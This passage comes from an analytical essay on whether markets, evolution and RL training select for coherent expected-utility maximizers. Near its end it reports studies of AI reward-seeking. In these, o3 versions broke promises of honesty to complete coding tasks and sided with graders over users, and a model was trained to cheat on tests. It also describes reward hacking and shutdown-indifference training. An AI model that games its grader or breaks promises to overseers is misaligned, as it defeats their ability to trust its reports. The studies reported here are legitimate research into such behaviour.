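Incomplete preferences also have odd consequences for gambles. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023), Mira loves marbles and matchsticks for very different reasons. Suppose she has two utility functions. A jar of marbles scores 6 on one and 2 on the other, a box of matchsticks scores 2 and 6, and a small bag of both scores 3 and 3. She can't compare the bag with either the marbles or the matchsticks, because each scores higher than the bag on one function and lower on the other. But a coin flip between the marbles and the matchsticks has an expected score of 4 on both functions, so she strictly prefers it to the bag, even though she prefers neither possible result to the bag.

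This breaks an axiom that Lederman (2023) introduces in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Under this axiom, if you strictly prefer one lottery to another, you should strictly prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Complete preferences that fit expected utility theory always satisfy it. Lederman proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both this axiom and independence, and asks whether the puzzle shows that rationality requires completeness. Even if it does, Mira loses nothing by taking the coin flip, so the puzzle gives no reason to expect training or competition to change her.

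Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on AI alignment, made the broadest defence of expected utility theory. Kosoy thought Thornley had attacked a weak version of the case for it, and that the stronger version doesn't depend on a single theorem about dominated strategies. In Kosoy's view, we should judge expected utility by the theories built on it, such as learning theory and game theory, and by how well those theories capture what it means to pursue a goal. Thornley agreed with much of this, but replied that the weak version had been prominent for years and that its failure matters in practice, because incomplete preferences might help keep AI systems from resisting shutdown.

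Kosoy's argument is a good reason to use expected utility when modelling a system we already believe pursues goals. It gives less support to the prediction that a system with incomplete preferences will come to have complete ones, because some process would have to fill the gaps.

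## Do markets and evolution favour expected utility maximizers?

Training, markets and natural selection are usually proposed as the processes that would fill gaps in an agent's preferences or remove cycles from them. Each tends to keep whatever gets better results, so how strongly it selects against a particular incoherence depends on how much that incoherence harms the agent's results and how hard it is to remove.

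### What exploitability costs

A flaw that nobody exploits may do no harm. The dean could run his scheme because he knew the candidate's preferences, wanted her money and controlled all three jobs. To exploit an AI system with circular preferences over rare minerals, someone would have to know about those preferences and have the minerals to trade. Ordinary circumstances can also lead an agent to waste resources without any exploiter, as in Omohundro's drive around the bay, but this gives the agent a reason to fix only the circular preferences that are likely to come up.

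Most real exploitation works by means other than money pumps. Exploitative employers rely on economic power, fraudsters on false information, and successful stock traders on knowing more than the people they trade with. These methods work even on a perfectly coherent victim, so an adversary who can't find a money pump can use one of them instead.

Making a system's preferences consistent also takes effort that could instead go into teaching it to recognize fraud. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that many of the decisions people face are computationally intractable to solve optimally. Acting only "as if" one maximized expected utility doesn't avoid this difficulty, because an agent whose choices always match the solution must have solved the problem somehow. A coarser model of the world makes the calculation easier but leaves out details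 that may matter.

A system with cyclic preferences may even have a reason to pass them on to a successor it designs. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make its successor's preferences transitive, it has to change one of these. If it makes the successor prefer A to C, the successor will pay to replace C with A, which the original system considers a change for the worse. This is a problem for Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will remove every vulnerability they find.

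Company boards show that an institution can do well under competition with a decision procedure that allows circles. Suppose that three directors rank a new factory, the purchase of a rival and a dividend:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | dividend | factory | rival |
| Bob | factory | rival | dividend |
| Carol | rival | dividend | factory |

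The board prefers the factory to the rival, the rival to the dividend, and the dividend to the factory, each by two votes to one. Many boards still decide by majority vote. Presumably these circles rarely do much harm, or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. A board can also protect itself by refusing to reopen a settled question, much as the resolute candidate kept to her plan.

Some pressure towards coherence remains, because an incoherence that often does harm and is easy to fix is still worth removing. This supports a weaker version of the avoidance premise, in which systems come closer to maximizing expected utility than they would without this pressure, mainly in situations that they often meet or that others are likely to exploit.

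### Firms that maximize and firms that last

Levine's suggestion that competition may select for maximizers is an old idea in economics. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace it to a 1950s debate about whether firms maximize profits. Milton Friedman argued that natural selection among firms helps justify assuming that they do. Armen Alchian argued more cautiously that a firm survives by making a positive profit, which only requires it to do better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

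Uncertainty causes a further problem. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends, with later dividends counting for less. As Blume and Easley explain, such a firm pays out whatever it holds above a certain level. Its reserves therefore never exceed that level, and sooner or later a run of losses exhausts them. Firms that hold back more money have some chance of surviving forever. If new firms follow varied enough policies, nearly all the survivors will eventually be firms that did not maximize profits.

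### A bet with favourable odds

The same thing can happen to a single bettor. Suppose she starts with £100 and can bet at even money in each round, with a 60% chance of winning. To maximize her expected wealth, she stakes everything every round, because each pound staked returns £1.20 on average. Her chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. As the rounds continue, her probability of ruin approaches 1.

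Now suppose that she stakes a fixed fraction $f$ of her wealth. A win multiplies her wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. In the long run she wins about 60% of the rounds, so the logarithm of her wealth grows at an average rate of

$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f)$$

per round. This is highest where $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 0.2$. The growth rate there is about 0.020, or 2% a round.

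| Stake in each round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £724 | £450 |
| 20% | £5,050 | £749 |
| 40% | £220,000 | £78 |
| 100% | £8.3 billion | £0 |

The £8.3 billion comes entirely from the tiny chance of winning all 100 rounds, which would yield an astronomical fortune. Staking 20% follows the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth.

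Both bettors maximize expected utility. Utility is wealth for the one who stakes everything and the logarithm of wealth for the one who stakes 20%. Neither can be money-pumped, and neither strategy dominates the other. But the first bettor almost certainly goes broke, while the second almost certainly grows rich. Survival here depends on which utility function the agent has, not just on whether the agent is coherent.

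Incoherent preferences need not ruin a bettor in this game either. Someone who shows Allais's pattern when choosing between million-dollar prizes, but always stakes 20% here, would almost certainly outlast the bettor who stakes everything. Blume and Easley report a similar result for markets, where traders with rational investment rules can lose out to traders with irrational ones.

### Which traders survive?

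In a market, the odds depend on what the other traders believe. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, work through a simple case in which one of two events, A or B, happens in each round. Traders can buy one claim that pays out if A happens and another that pays out if B happens. They all have logarithmic utility and save the same share of their wealth, and each trader divides her savings between the two claims according to her own probabilities for A and B.

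Suppose that A has a true probability of 60%. One trader believes this, another believes 80%, and each starts with half the wealth. The price of a claim on A is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, which is 0.7. If A happens, the accurate trader's share of the wealth falls to 0.5 × 0.6/0.7, or about 43%. If B happens, it rises to 0.5 × 0.4/0.3, or about 67%. The logarithm of her wealth relative to the other trader's grows by an average of

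$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.105$$

per round, so in the long run she gains about 11% on her rival in each round and ends up with almost everything.

That sum measures how far the other trader's beliefs are from the truth. Blume and Easley combine this error, written $I$, with the trader's discount factor $\beta$, which is higher the more she values future consumption, to form a survival index:

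$$s = \ln\beta - I$$

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything. In this example $\beta$ is also the fraction of wealth a trader saves, so a more patient trader can make up for being less accurate by saving more. If the accurate trader saved 88% of her wealth in each round and the inaccurate one saved 98%, the inaccurate one would win.

More general theorems support this picture. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that accurate predictors prosper among traders who choose how much to save and have equal discount factors. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that when markets are complete, meaning traders can bet on every possible event, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. Attitudes to risk make no difference, unlike in the repeated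 bet. These models exclude the bettor who stakes everything, because they assume that traders find consuming nothing so bad that they never risk it in a state they consider possible.

Every trader in these models already maximizes expected utility, so the theorems show only which maximizers survive. They do not show that markets select for rationality, though they are often cited as if they did. Savage's axioms place no limits on a trader's forecasts, so she can satisfy them and still hold beliefs that ruin her.

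Models that include traders who violate the axioms are better evidence for the coherence argument, and they partly support it. Ambiguity-averse traders prefer known odds to unknown ones. Some models give such a trader a set of probability distributions and assume that she picks the portfolio whose worst case across that set is best. According to Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, Condie found that these traders can lose everything to accurate expected utility maximizers when the economy's total resources vary. When total resources are constant, they can survive but have no effect on prices. Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2015), in *Survival with ambiguity*, studied a smoother form of ambiguity aversion and also found that ambiguity-averse traders can survive without influencing long-run prices when total resources carry no risk. In that case, these traders fully insure themselves and so behave like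 expected utility maximizers with correct beliefs.

Easley and Yang (2015), in *Loss aversion, survival and asset prices*, found that markets can also eliminate investors who give extra weight to losses, if their portfolios are further than their rivals' from the one an investor with logarithmic utility would hold. Coherent investors can also hold portfolios far from that one, so distance from it is not the same as incoherence.

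Even accurate beliefs may not protect a trader when markets are incomplete. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, an asset doubles the money put into it. One trader knows this, but the market gives her no way to bet against an optimist who expects the money to triple. With the preferences Blume and Easley assume, she saves a quarter of her wealth in each round, and he saves three eighths because he expects a better return. Both receive the same return, so his wealth grows by half relative to hers in every round. If they start with equal wealth, she holds less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten rounds.

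The results for complete markets also have limits. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, found that selection for accurate forecasters holds if either the economy's resources or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, but that this result can't be extended much further. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, found that lucky traders with false beliefs can outlast accurate ones when the number of traders is infinite.

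### When everyone takes the same risk

Rational agents can also fail together. In the model in *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), every rational investor holds the same diversified portfolio because it maximizes the chance of avoiding a catastrophic loss. Eventually a crash ruins them all. Some irrational investors survive because they hold unusual assets that do well in the crash, even though each had a lower chance of surviving than a rational investor did.

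Shared risk has a similar effect in evolution. Imagine insects that breed once and die. An insect that lays its eggs on a hill leaves 1.5 surviving offspring on average in both dry and flood years. One that lays them by a stream leaves four in a dry year and none in a flood year, and the two kinds of year are equally common. The stream gives two offspring on average, so an insect that maximizes its expected number of offspring chooses the stream. But the first flood wipes out every lineage that always lays there.

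Suppose instead that a fraction $f$ of a lineage goes to the stream each year. The typical yearly growth factor is then

$$\sqrt{(1.5 + 2.5f)\times 1.5(1-f)}$$

which is highest at $f = 0.2$. A lineage in which each insect goes to the stream with probability 20% grows by a factor of about 1.55 a year, compared with 1.50 for a lineage that always uses the hill.

Selection therefore favours insects that choose at random. If the stream gave 4.1 offspring in dry years instead of four, the best probability of choosing it would rise only from 20% to 21%, so under the dollar test these insects would seem to have a preferential gap between the hill and the stream.

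Selection can also favour one risk over another when the two are identical for the individual. If each nest by the stream had a separate 50% chance of flooding, an insect would still have the same odds of leaving four offspring or none. But a large lineage would lose only about half its nests each year, so it would double in size. An insect that cared only about its own number of offspring would be indifferent between shared and separate flood risks, whereas selection strongly favours choosing separate ones.

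The lineage as a whole acts like the bettor who stakes 20%, with a utility equal to the logarithm of its growth. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012) makes the general point that behaviour can be irrational for the individual but not for the population. The model in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (2014) produces behaviour that looks like the result of selection between groups, although selection acts only on individuals. Both results suggest that selecting for success may produce coherence at a level other than the individual agent.

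### A bird with circular preferences

Evolution can favour intransitive choices even without shared risks. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal that gets food as fast as it can may violate transitivity. Such violations can arise because an option may soon disappear or a better one may come back.

A simplified example shows how this works. A bird eats berries, nuts and snails, which take different amounts of time to handle:

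| Food | Calories | Handling time | Chance of being there when the bird looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry | 10 | 1 minute | 50% |
| Nut | 17 | 2 minutes | 10% |
| Snail | 24 | 3 minutes | 50% |

The bird looks for food whenever it is free, and waits a minute if it finds none. The slower of two foods brings 7 more calories for each extra minute of handling. When the bird finds both at once, it should take the slower one if it usually gets less than 7 calories a minute. If it usually gets more, it should take the quicker one and go back to looking.

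| Foods in the area | Best possible average gain | Choice when both are there |
|---|---|---|
| Berries and nuts | 5.6 calories a minute | nut |
| Nuts and snails | 6.3 calories a minute | snail |
| Berries and snails | 7.3 calories a minute | berry |

The bird takes nuts over berries, snails over nuts, and berries over snails, and in each area no other rule would get it more food. When an area has all three foods, the bird's best average gain is 7.5 calories a minute, so it prefers berries to nuts and nuts to snails. Adding snails reverses its choice between berries and nuts, but its preferences no longer form a cycle that anyone could exploit.

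The same reasoning applies outside biology. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Some houses take longer to renovate than others, so a third house on the market may change which of the first two is the better purchase.

### Which violations disappear on a closer look?

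The bird's preferences are no longer circular if we describe its options more fully. Taking a snail means getting 24 calories and giving up three minutes, and the value of those minutes depends on what other food is around. The bird's preferences over total food gained are coherent.

An animal's internal state can have the same effect. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* starts from the idea that an option's value depends on both its properties and the chooser's state. A hungry bird may prefer a large meal that takes time to reach, while a well-fed one may prefer a smaller meal close to cover. If an experiment leaves the bird hungrier in some comparisons than in others, its choices may form a cycle even though its preferences in any one state do not.

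Biologists can measure hunger and handling time independently of the bird's choices, and can predict how those choices will change if they feed the bird first or remove the snails. The time stamps that made every trade of fruit coherent support no such predictions. Adding a detail to the description usefully explains away an apparent violation only if the detail supports predictions like these.

The board's circle came from combining directors with different rankings, but some circles seem to arise within individuals. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) reports tests of a nematode worm's preferences among three odours. At particular doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers traced this circle to the way odours affect one another's processing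 within single sensory neurons, so it did not come from combining worms with different rankings. Natural selection has evidently left this incoherence in place, perhaps because worms rarely meet those odours at those doses.

The same species can look highly coherent in other choices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) applied the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to test shoppers, and found that worms choose between foods as if they maximized utility. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male fruit flies rank females from different inbred strains in a consistent order, and that their choices help them produce more offspring. These results fit the weaker version of the avoidance premise, on which selection produces coherence where incoherence would reduce fitness.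 But the foraging models show that even this version must be applied carefully, because the behaviour that selection favours may be coherent only in terms of quantities that an observer hasn't thought to measure.

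## What does training a neural network select for?

Like markets and natural selection, the training of a neural network acts only on behavior in the conditions that actually arise. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a person or program scores the results with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Over many rounds, this raises the average reward the system earns in its training situations. Training on this reward removes a preference cycle or fills a preferential gap only if the cycle or gap lowers that average.

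### A choice that never comes up in training

Suppose a letting agency trains a program to choose flats. Flat A costs £800 a month and has 40 square metres, B costs £900 and has 45, and C costs £1,000 and has 50. In training, the program chooses between A and B and between B and C, and earns 1 point whenever it picks the cheaper flat. It never chooses between A and C. One policy that gets full marks always takes the cheaper flat. Another policy that gets full marks takes the cheaper flat unless the more expensive one is at least 8 square metres larger.

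| Choice | Part of training? | Always cheaper | Cheaper, with size exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | yes | A | A |
| B or C | yes | B | B |
| A or C | no | A | C |

The policy with the size exception has circular preferences, but both policies average 1 point per choice, so the reward doesn't favour either. If one choice in every hundred were between A and C, and the agency again rewarded the cheaper flat, the circular policy's average would drop to 0.99. A flaw that affected one choice in a million would lower the average by a millionth of a point. If the agency based its rewards on circular majority votes, like the company board's, training would reward circular preferences.

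When A against C never comes up, the program's choice depends on how the network generalizes, meaning how it extends what it has learned to new cases. Suppose the network gives each flat $X$ a score $s_X$ and chooses between flats with probability

$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_X-s_Y)}}$$

If training leads the program to choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 for each choice. Differences in score add, so the odds multiply, and the program will choose A over C with odds of 81 to 1, or about 99% of the time, even though it was never trained on that choice.

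There is some reason to expect networks to learn scores, because a thousand flats need only a thousand scores but form 499,500 pairs, far too many to learn one by one. But the size exception is also a compact rule that covers every pair, and a flat's score may change with the wording of the question or the other flats on the list. Pressure toward compact rules therefore makes transitive preferences more likely but does not guarantee them. This reason also differs from the one in the coherence argument, because the program becomes transitive without ever having lost anything through a cycle.

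### Staying close to the earlier model

Developers of language models often subtract a penalty from the reward to stop the model from drifting too far from a reference model, typically a copy from before this stage of training. For a given question, training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of giving answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward for that answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

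$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

Each answer's new probability is the reference model's probability for that answer multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. Training changes the odds of the better answer to $e$ to 1, so the trained model still gives the worse answer 27% of the time. That policy scores 0.62 on the full objective. Always giving the better answer would score only 0.31, because the penalty would subtract 0.69 from its reward of 1. A system that maximized expected reward would never give the worse answer, so in this case even fully successful training doesn't produce a maximizer of expected reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the difference hardly matters,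 since the model gives the worse answer only about once in 22,000 tries.

The penalty can also preserve incoherence already present in the reference model. Suppose the reference model picks flat C over flat A 90% of the time. If the two choices earn the same reward, the solution keeps those odds exactly. If A earns 1 point more and $\beta$ is 1, the odds of picking A over C rise from 1:9 to about 2.7:9, so the model still picks C 77% of the time. If it also usually picks A over B and B over C, its preferences remain circular even though training rewarded picking A over C.

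### Selection inside a network

The comparison with natural selection has an exact mathematical form. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents a theorem that Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997. As the size of each update shrinks, a simple learning rule comes to follow the replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe how the shares of different types in a population change:

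$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the system takes action $i$, $r_i$ is the reward for that action, and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Actions that earn more than the average become more common, but the speed depends on how common they already are. Suppose one action earns 1 and every other action earns 0. If the system takes the rewarded action half the time, that action's share grows about 250 times as fast as it would if the system took it once in a thousand tries. If the system never takes an action, that action's share can't grow at all. A coherent policy may therefore earn more than the current one and still not emerge, because training has no examples of it to reinforce.

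Traits that earn no reward can spread too. Imagine that a model sets out half its answers as tables, and that 80% of those answers are correct, compared with 60% of the rest. If training keeps only the correct answers, tables will make up 0.40/0.70, or 57%, of what remains, though nobody rewarded tables. The Price equation, another borrowing from evolutionary theory, gives the size of this change. When the trait of each individual answer stays fixed, it is

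$$\Delta\bar s = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(s,\frac{w}{\bar w}\right)$$

where $s$ measures the trait, $w$ is the answer's success, and bars mark averages.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation on features of a model's internal activity. The researchers trained a language model on school maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. They adjusted only the layers after layer 12 and measured the features at layer 12, so training could change how often the model produced a text, but not that text's features. Over 20 updates, the equation's predictions closely matched the measured changes, whether a feature's initial correlation with correctness was positive, negative or negligible. The features levelled off early, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

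Selection can act on parts of a network separately. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, favours describing models in terms of computations that influence their actions, may be active only in certain contexts, and gain or lose influence through selection. One such computation might make a network save money when renting flats, while another makes it spend freely when booking hotels. Both could earn full reward in their own settings. Training would make them consistent only if it included tasks where their inconsistency reduced reward, such as planning a single budget for rent and travel.

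### Learning to forecast

Reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities more coherent as a side effect. Andrews reports that Chandak and co-authors (2025) used it to train models on the outcomes of forecasts, and the models became less open to arbitrage on a benchmark that compares logically related forecasts, though the training didn't directly target consistency.

Training might make a model's probabilities coherent, as a small example shows. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and dry weather a 60% chance. The Brier score, a common penalty, squares the difference between each forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two forecasts get a total penalty of $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$ whether or not it rains. Forecasting 50% for each would get a lower penalty, 0.50, in both cases. Even if the two questions come up on different days, learning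 the true frequencies will make the model's answers coherent, because those frequencies add up to 100%.

This is good evidence for the avoidance premise as it applies to beliefs, but preferences have no similar external standard. A forecast can be checked against the weather, but only the agency's choice of reward determines whether its program should pick flat A over flat C.

Developers can also reward coherence on purpose. Andrews proposes penalizing a model by the guaranteed profit, per pound staked, that a bettor could make from its stated probabilities. Given the two rain forecasts, a bettor who stakes 50p against rain and 50p against dry weather gains 10p whatever happens, so the penalty would be 0.1. A similar penalty could apply to choices that fail Afriat's test. If developers adopt such penalties, future models may become more coherent by design, without any pressure from exploitation.

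### What must a competent system be like?

Other results concern what a policy must look like if it performs well, however it was trained. For example, a cleaning robot is in a house with three rooms, each with a door to the other two. It has one move left, and only the room in which it finishes matters. Its policy is always to stay where it is. Staying in a room is optimal only if that room is worth at least as much as each of the others. Since the robot would stay in any of the three, its policy can be optimal only if all three rooms are worth the same.

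Wentworth and Lorell's toy coherence theorem generalizes this example. If a policy chooses final state A over B in one state and B over A in another, when both were available, it can be optimal only if A and B have equal value. If a chain of such reversals links every possible final state, the policy is optimal only when all final states have equal value. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for some assignment of unequal values.

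The theorem involves no trades or adversaries, and a version holds for policies that are only close to optimal. Shah's construction, which gives a point for each action the system takes, doesn't apply here because only the final state can have value. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence meaningfully constrains the behavior of a system trying to influence something far in the future.

The theorem applies only when every action has a certain result and the robot always knows which room it is in, so it can't show how the robot would weigh probabilities, which is the main subject of expected utility theory. It also excludes fairly few policies. A robot that stays in the kitchen or the hall but always leaves the study for the hall passes the test, because we can assign equal value to the kitchen and hall and less to the study.

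One reader of the post found it more plausible that a maximizer from this restricted class would be dangerous, but asked why we should expect a superintelligence to be one. Part of an answer might be that developers often reward only the end of a long task, such as whether a finished program passes its tests. That favours policies that produce the rewarded final states on the training tasks, but it doesn't ensure that the system will value the same final states in new tasks.

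Competence also puts limits on what a system can be ignorant of. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep making good decisions when someone alters how their surroundings work. Suppose an agent treats patients of two types. Drug A can cure only the first type and drug B only the second. Experimenters vary the mix of patients, tell the agent what it is, and find that the agent switches from B to A when the first type passes a quarter of the total. At that point the drugs must do equally well overall, so

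$$\tfrac14 a = \tfrac34 b$$

and drug A's cure rate for its own type, $a$, must be three times drug B's, $b$. For almost all problems of the kind that Richens and Everitt consider, an observer can repeat this trick to recover a causal model of everything that affects the agent's score. The model is exact if the agent is optimal and approximate if the agent is close to optimal. The observer has to know what the agent's score depends on, and the agent's decision must not change the other things that affect the score.

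Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for tasks with many steps. Their agent receives a goal made of up to $n$ sub-goals. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the chance that the best possible agent would have. Its policy then determines the probability $P$ that any given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

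$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose pushing a door opens it half the time. If an agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals with up to 201 sub-goals, we can estimate that probability from its policy to within about 5 percentage points. The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues, since a competent agent goes for the likelier one. Even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it can pick the likelier alternative for long enough sequences of sub-goals.

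The proof assumes a finite, fully visible environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption of full visibility. The result doesn't extend to agents that consider only the next step, because their optimal policies may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

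These theorems recover a world model from an agent's behaviour and a known goal, but they don't show which goal a trained system will have. They also assume competence rather than rationality. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorems don't require the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern or Savage, which current agents violate. An agent can meet the theorems' conditions by pursuing whichever goal it is given, without a stable ranking of the goals.

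### The reward and the goal

Training adjusts a network to earn reward, but the trained network may pursue something else. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses, and the network may never receive it as an input. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it often ran straight past it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where a system stays capable in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. Running right and seeking the coin earned equal reward in training, just as the two policies for choosing flats did.

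An agent's goal can also change during training while the reward stays the same. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to take the shortest path to cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. In a third phase, it went directly to the cheese. An agent that always heads for the corner can be just as coherent as one that seeks the cheese, so even if we knew that training would produce coherent preferences, we couldn't predict from that alone which of these agents to expect.

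Language models may detect that they are being trained and graded, so they could also have reward as a goal. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. A system that steers a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game is hacking its reward, but it isn't seeking reward because it has no concept of it. A model that considers faking its test results, and decides against it only because a grader might notice, is seeking reward while behaving as intended.

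A reward-seeker and an honest model can behave identically in training, so researchers have to distinguish them some other way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by changing what models believe. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leaders of OpenAI value honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents had to set the two authorities against each other because, in early trials that described only one authority's wishes, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

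The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor to be honest and then had to break the promise to complete a coding task:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
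| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents made the earlier version break far fewer promises than before, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that they drew its attention to honesty in general. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than the levels in the table, and harmless questions of coding style gave similar results. Across 14 coding tests, the models became more likely during training to side with the grader over users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

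This doesn't happen in every training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it casts more doubt on how general the finding is than on the result for o3.

How coherent a reward-seeker looks depends on how we describe its options. If we describe them by the promises kept and tasks completed, its preferences reverse whenever its beliefs about the grader change, but they may be perfectly consistent if we describe the options by the grader's approval. Training that strengthens reward-seeking could therefore bring a model closer to maximizing a single quantity. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, and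 they measured it mainly on coding tasks. A model might reason about graders when it writes code and rely on ordinary habits of helpfulness in conversation. Their test also doesn't show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification.

*Physics of RL* offers a reason why such a goal might spread. In its toy mathematical model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because a trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all of them. With enough variety, reward-seeking can dominate in the model even if it was very rare at the start. This would also favour other strategies that work everywhere, including following the developer's intentions if the rewards match them.

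Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, aims to replace qualitative arguments of this kind with measurement. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal account of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and checks it on several reinforcement learning setups. A method like this could in principle measure whether training makes circular preferences rarer, and through which pressures. That would test the avoidance premise much more directly than an analogy with markets or animals does.

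### Training an agent to have a preferential gap

Ordinary reinforcement learning selects against preferential gaps to some extent. If an agent can always tell which state it is in, and each action's reward depends only on that state and action, at least one optimal policy involves no randomness. An agent that learns such a policy makes the same choice every time it is in a given state, so it has no gaps if preferences are defined by behaviour.

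Thornley and colleagues changed the reward to train agents with no preference about how long they run before someone shuts them down, because such agents wouldn't give up anything to delay or hasten their shutdown. Their method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and prevents it from telling which choices it has already made.

A simplified case with two runs shows the effect. In each run, the agent picks a short or a long route and earns the share of the available coins that it collects, up to a maximum of 1. Its reward for the second run halves if it picks the same length again. Suppose it always collects every coin on its route:

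- Always picking the long route earns $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$.
- Flipping a fair coin each time earns 2 if the lengths differ and 1.5 if they match, for an average of 1.75.

Flipping a fair coin to choose between the short and long routes is the best policy for an agent that can't tell the runs apart. Adding another coin to collect on the long route doesn't change this, because the reward counts only the share of available coins that the agent collects. But given two long routes with the same coins available, the agent will take the one on which it can collect more. It therefore passes the dollar test for a gap between short and long runs, but still has preferences between runs of the same length.

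Thornley and colleagues found that the method worked well on simple reinforcement learning agents. This shows that training can produce an agent that has incomplete preferences and can still pursue goals. The training process can still maximize expected reward, because the agent's coin flips maximize its average reward over the pair of runs, much as the insects' random choices maximized the growth of their lineage. The result required a reward designed for the purpose, so it doesn't suggest that ordinary training will leave preferences incomplete. It also doesn't show what would happen in Omohundro's case, where a system can inspect and rewrite its own preferences, because the agents tested were too simple.

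## How consistent are the preferences of language models?

Thornley and colleagues needed a special reward to produce preferential gaps in simple agents. Developers train language models in a more ordinary way, mostly to predict text and give useful answers, so studying these models can show what preferences such training produces. Researchers can question a model thousands of times, usually by describing two outcomes and asking which it prefers. They count the model as preferring the outcome it picks more often, regardless of how it produces its answers.

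### A utility function fitted to forced choices

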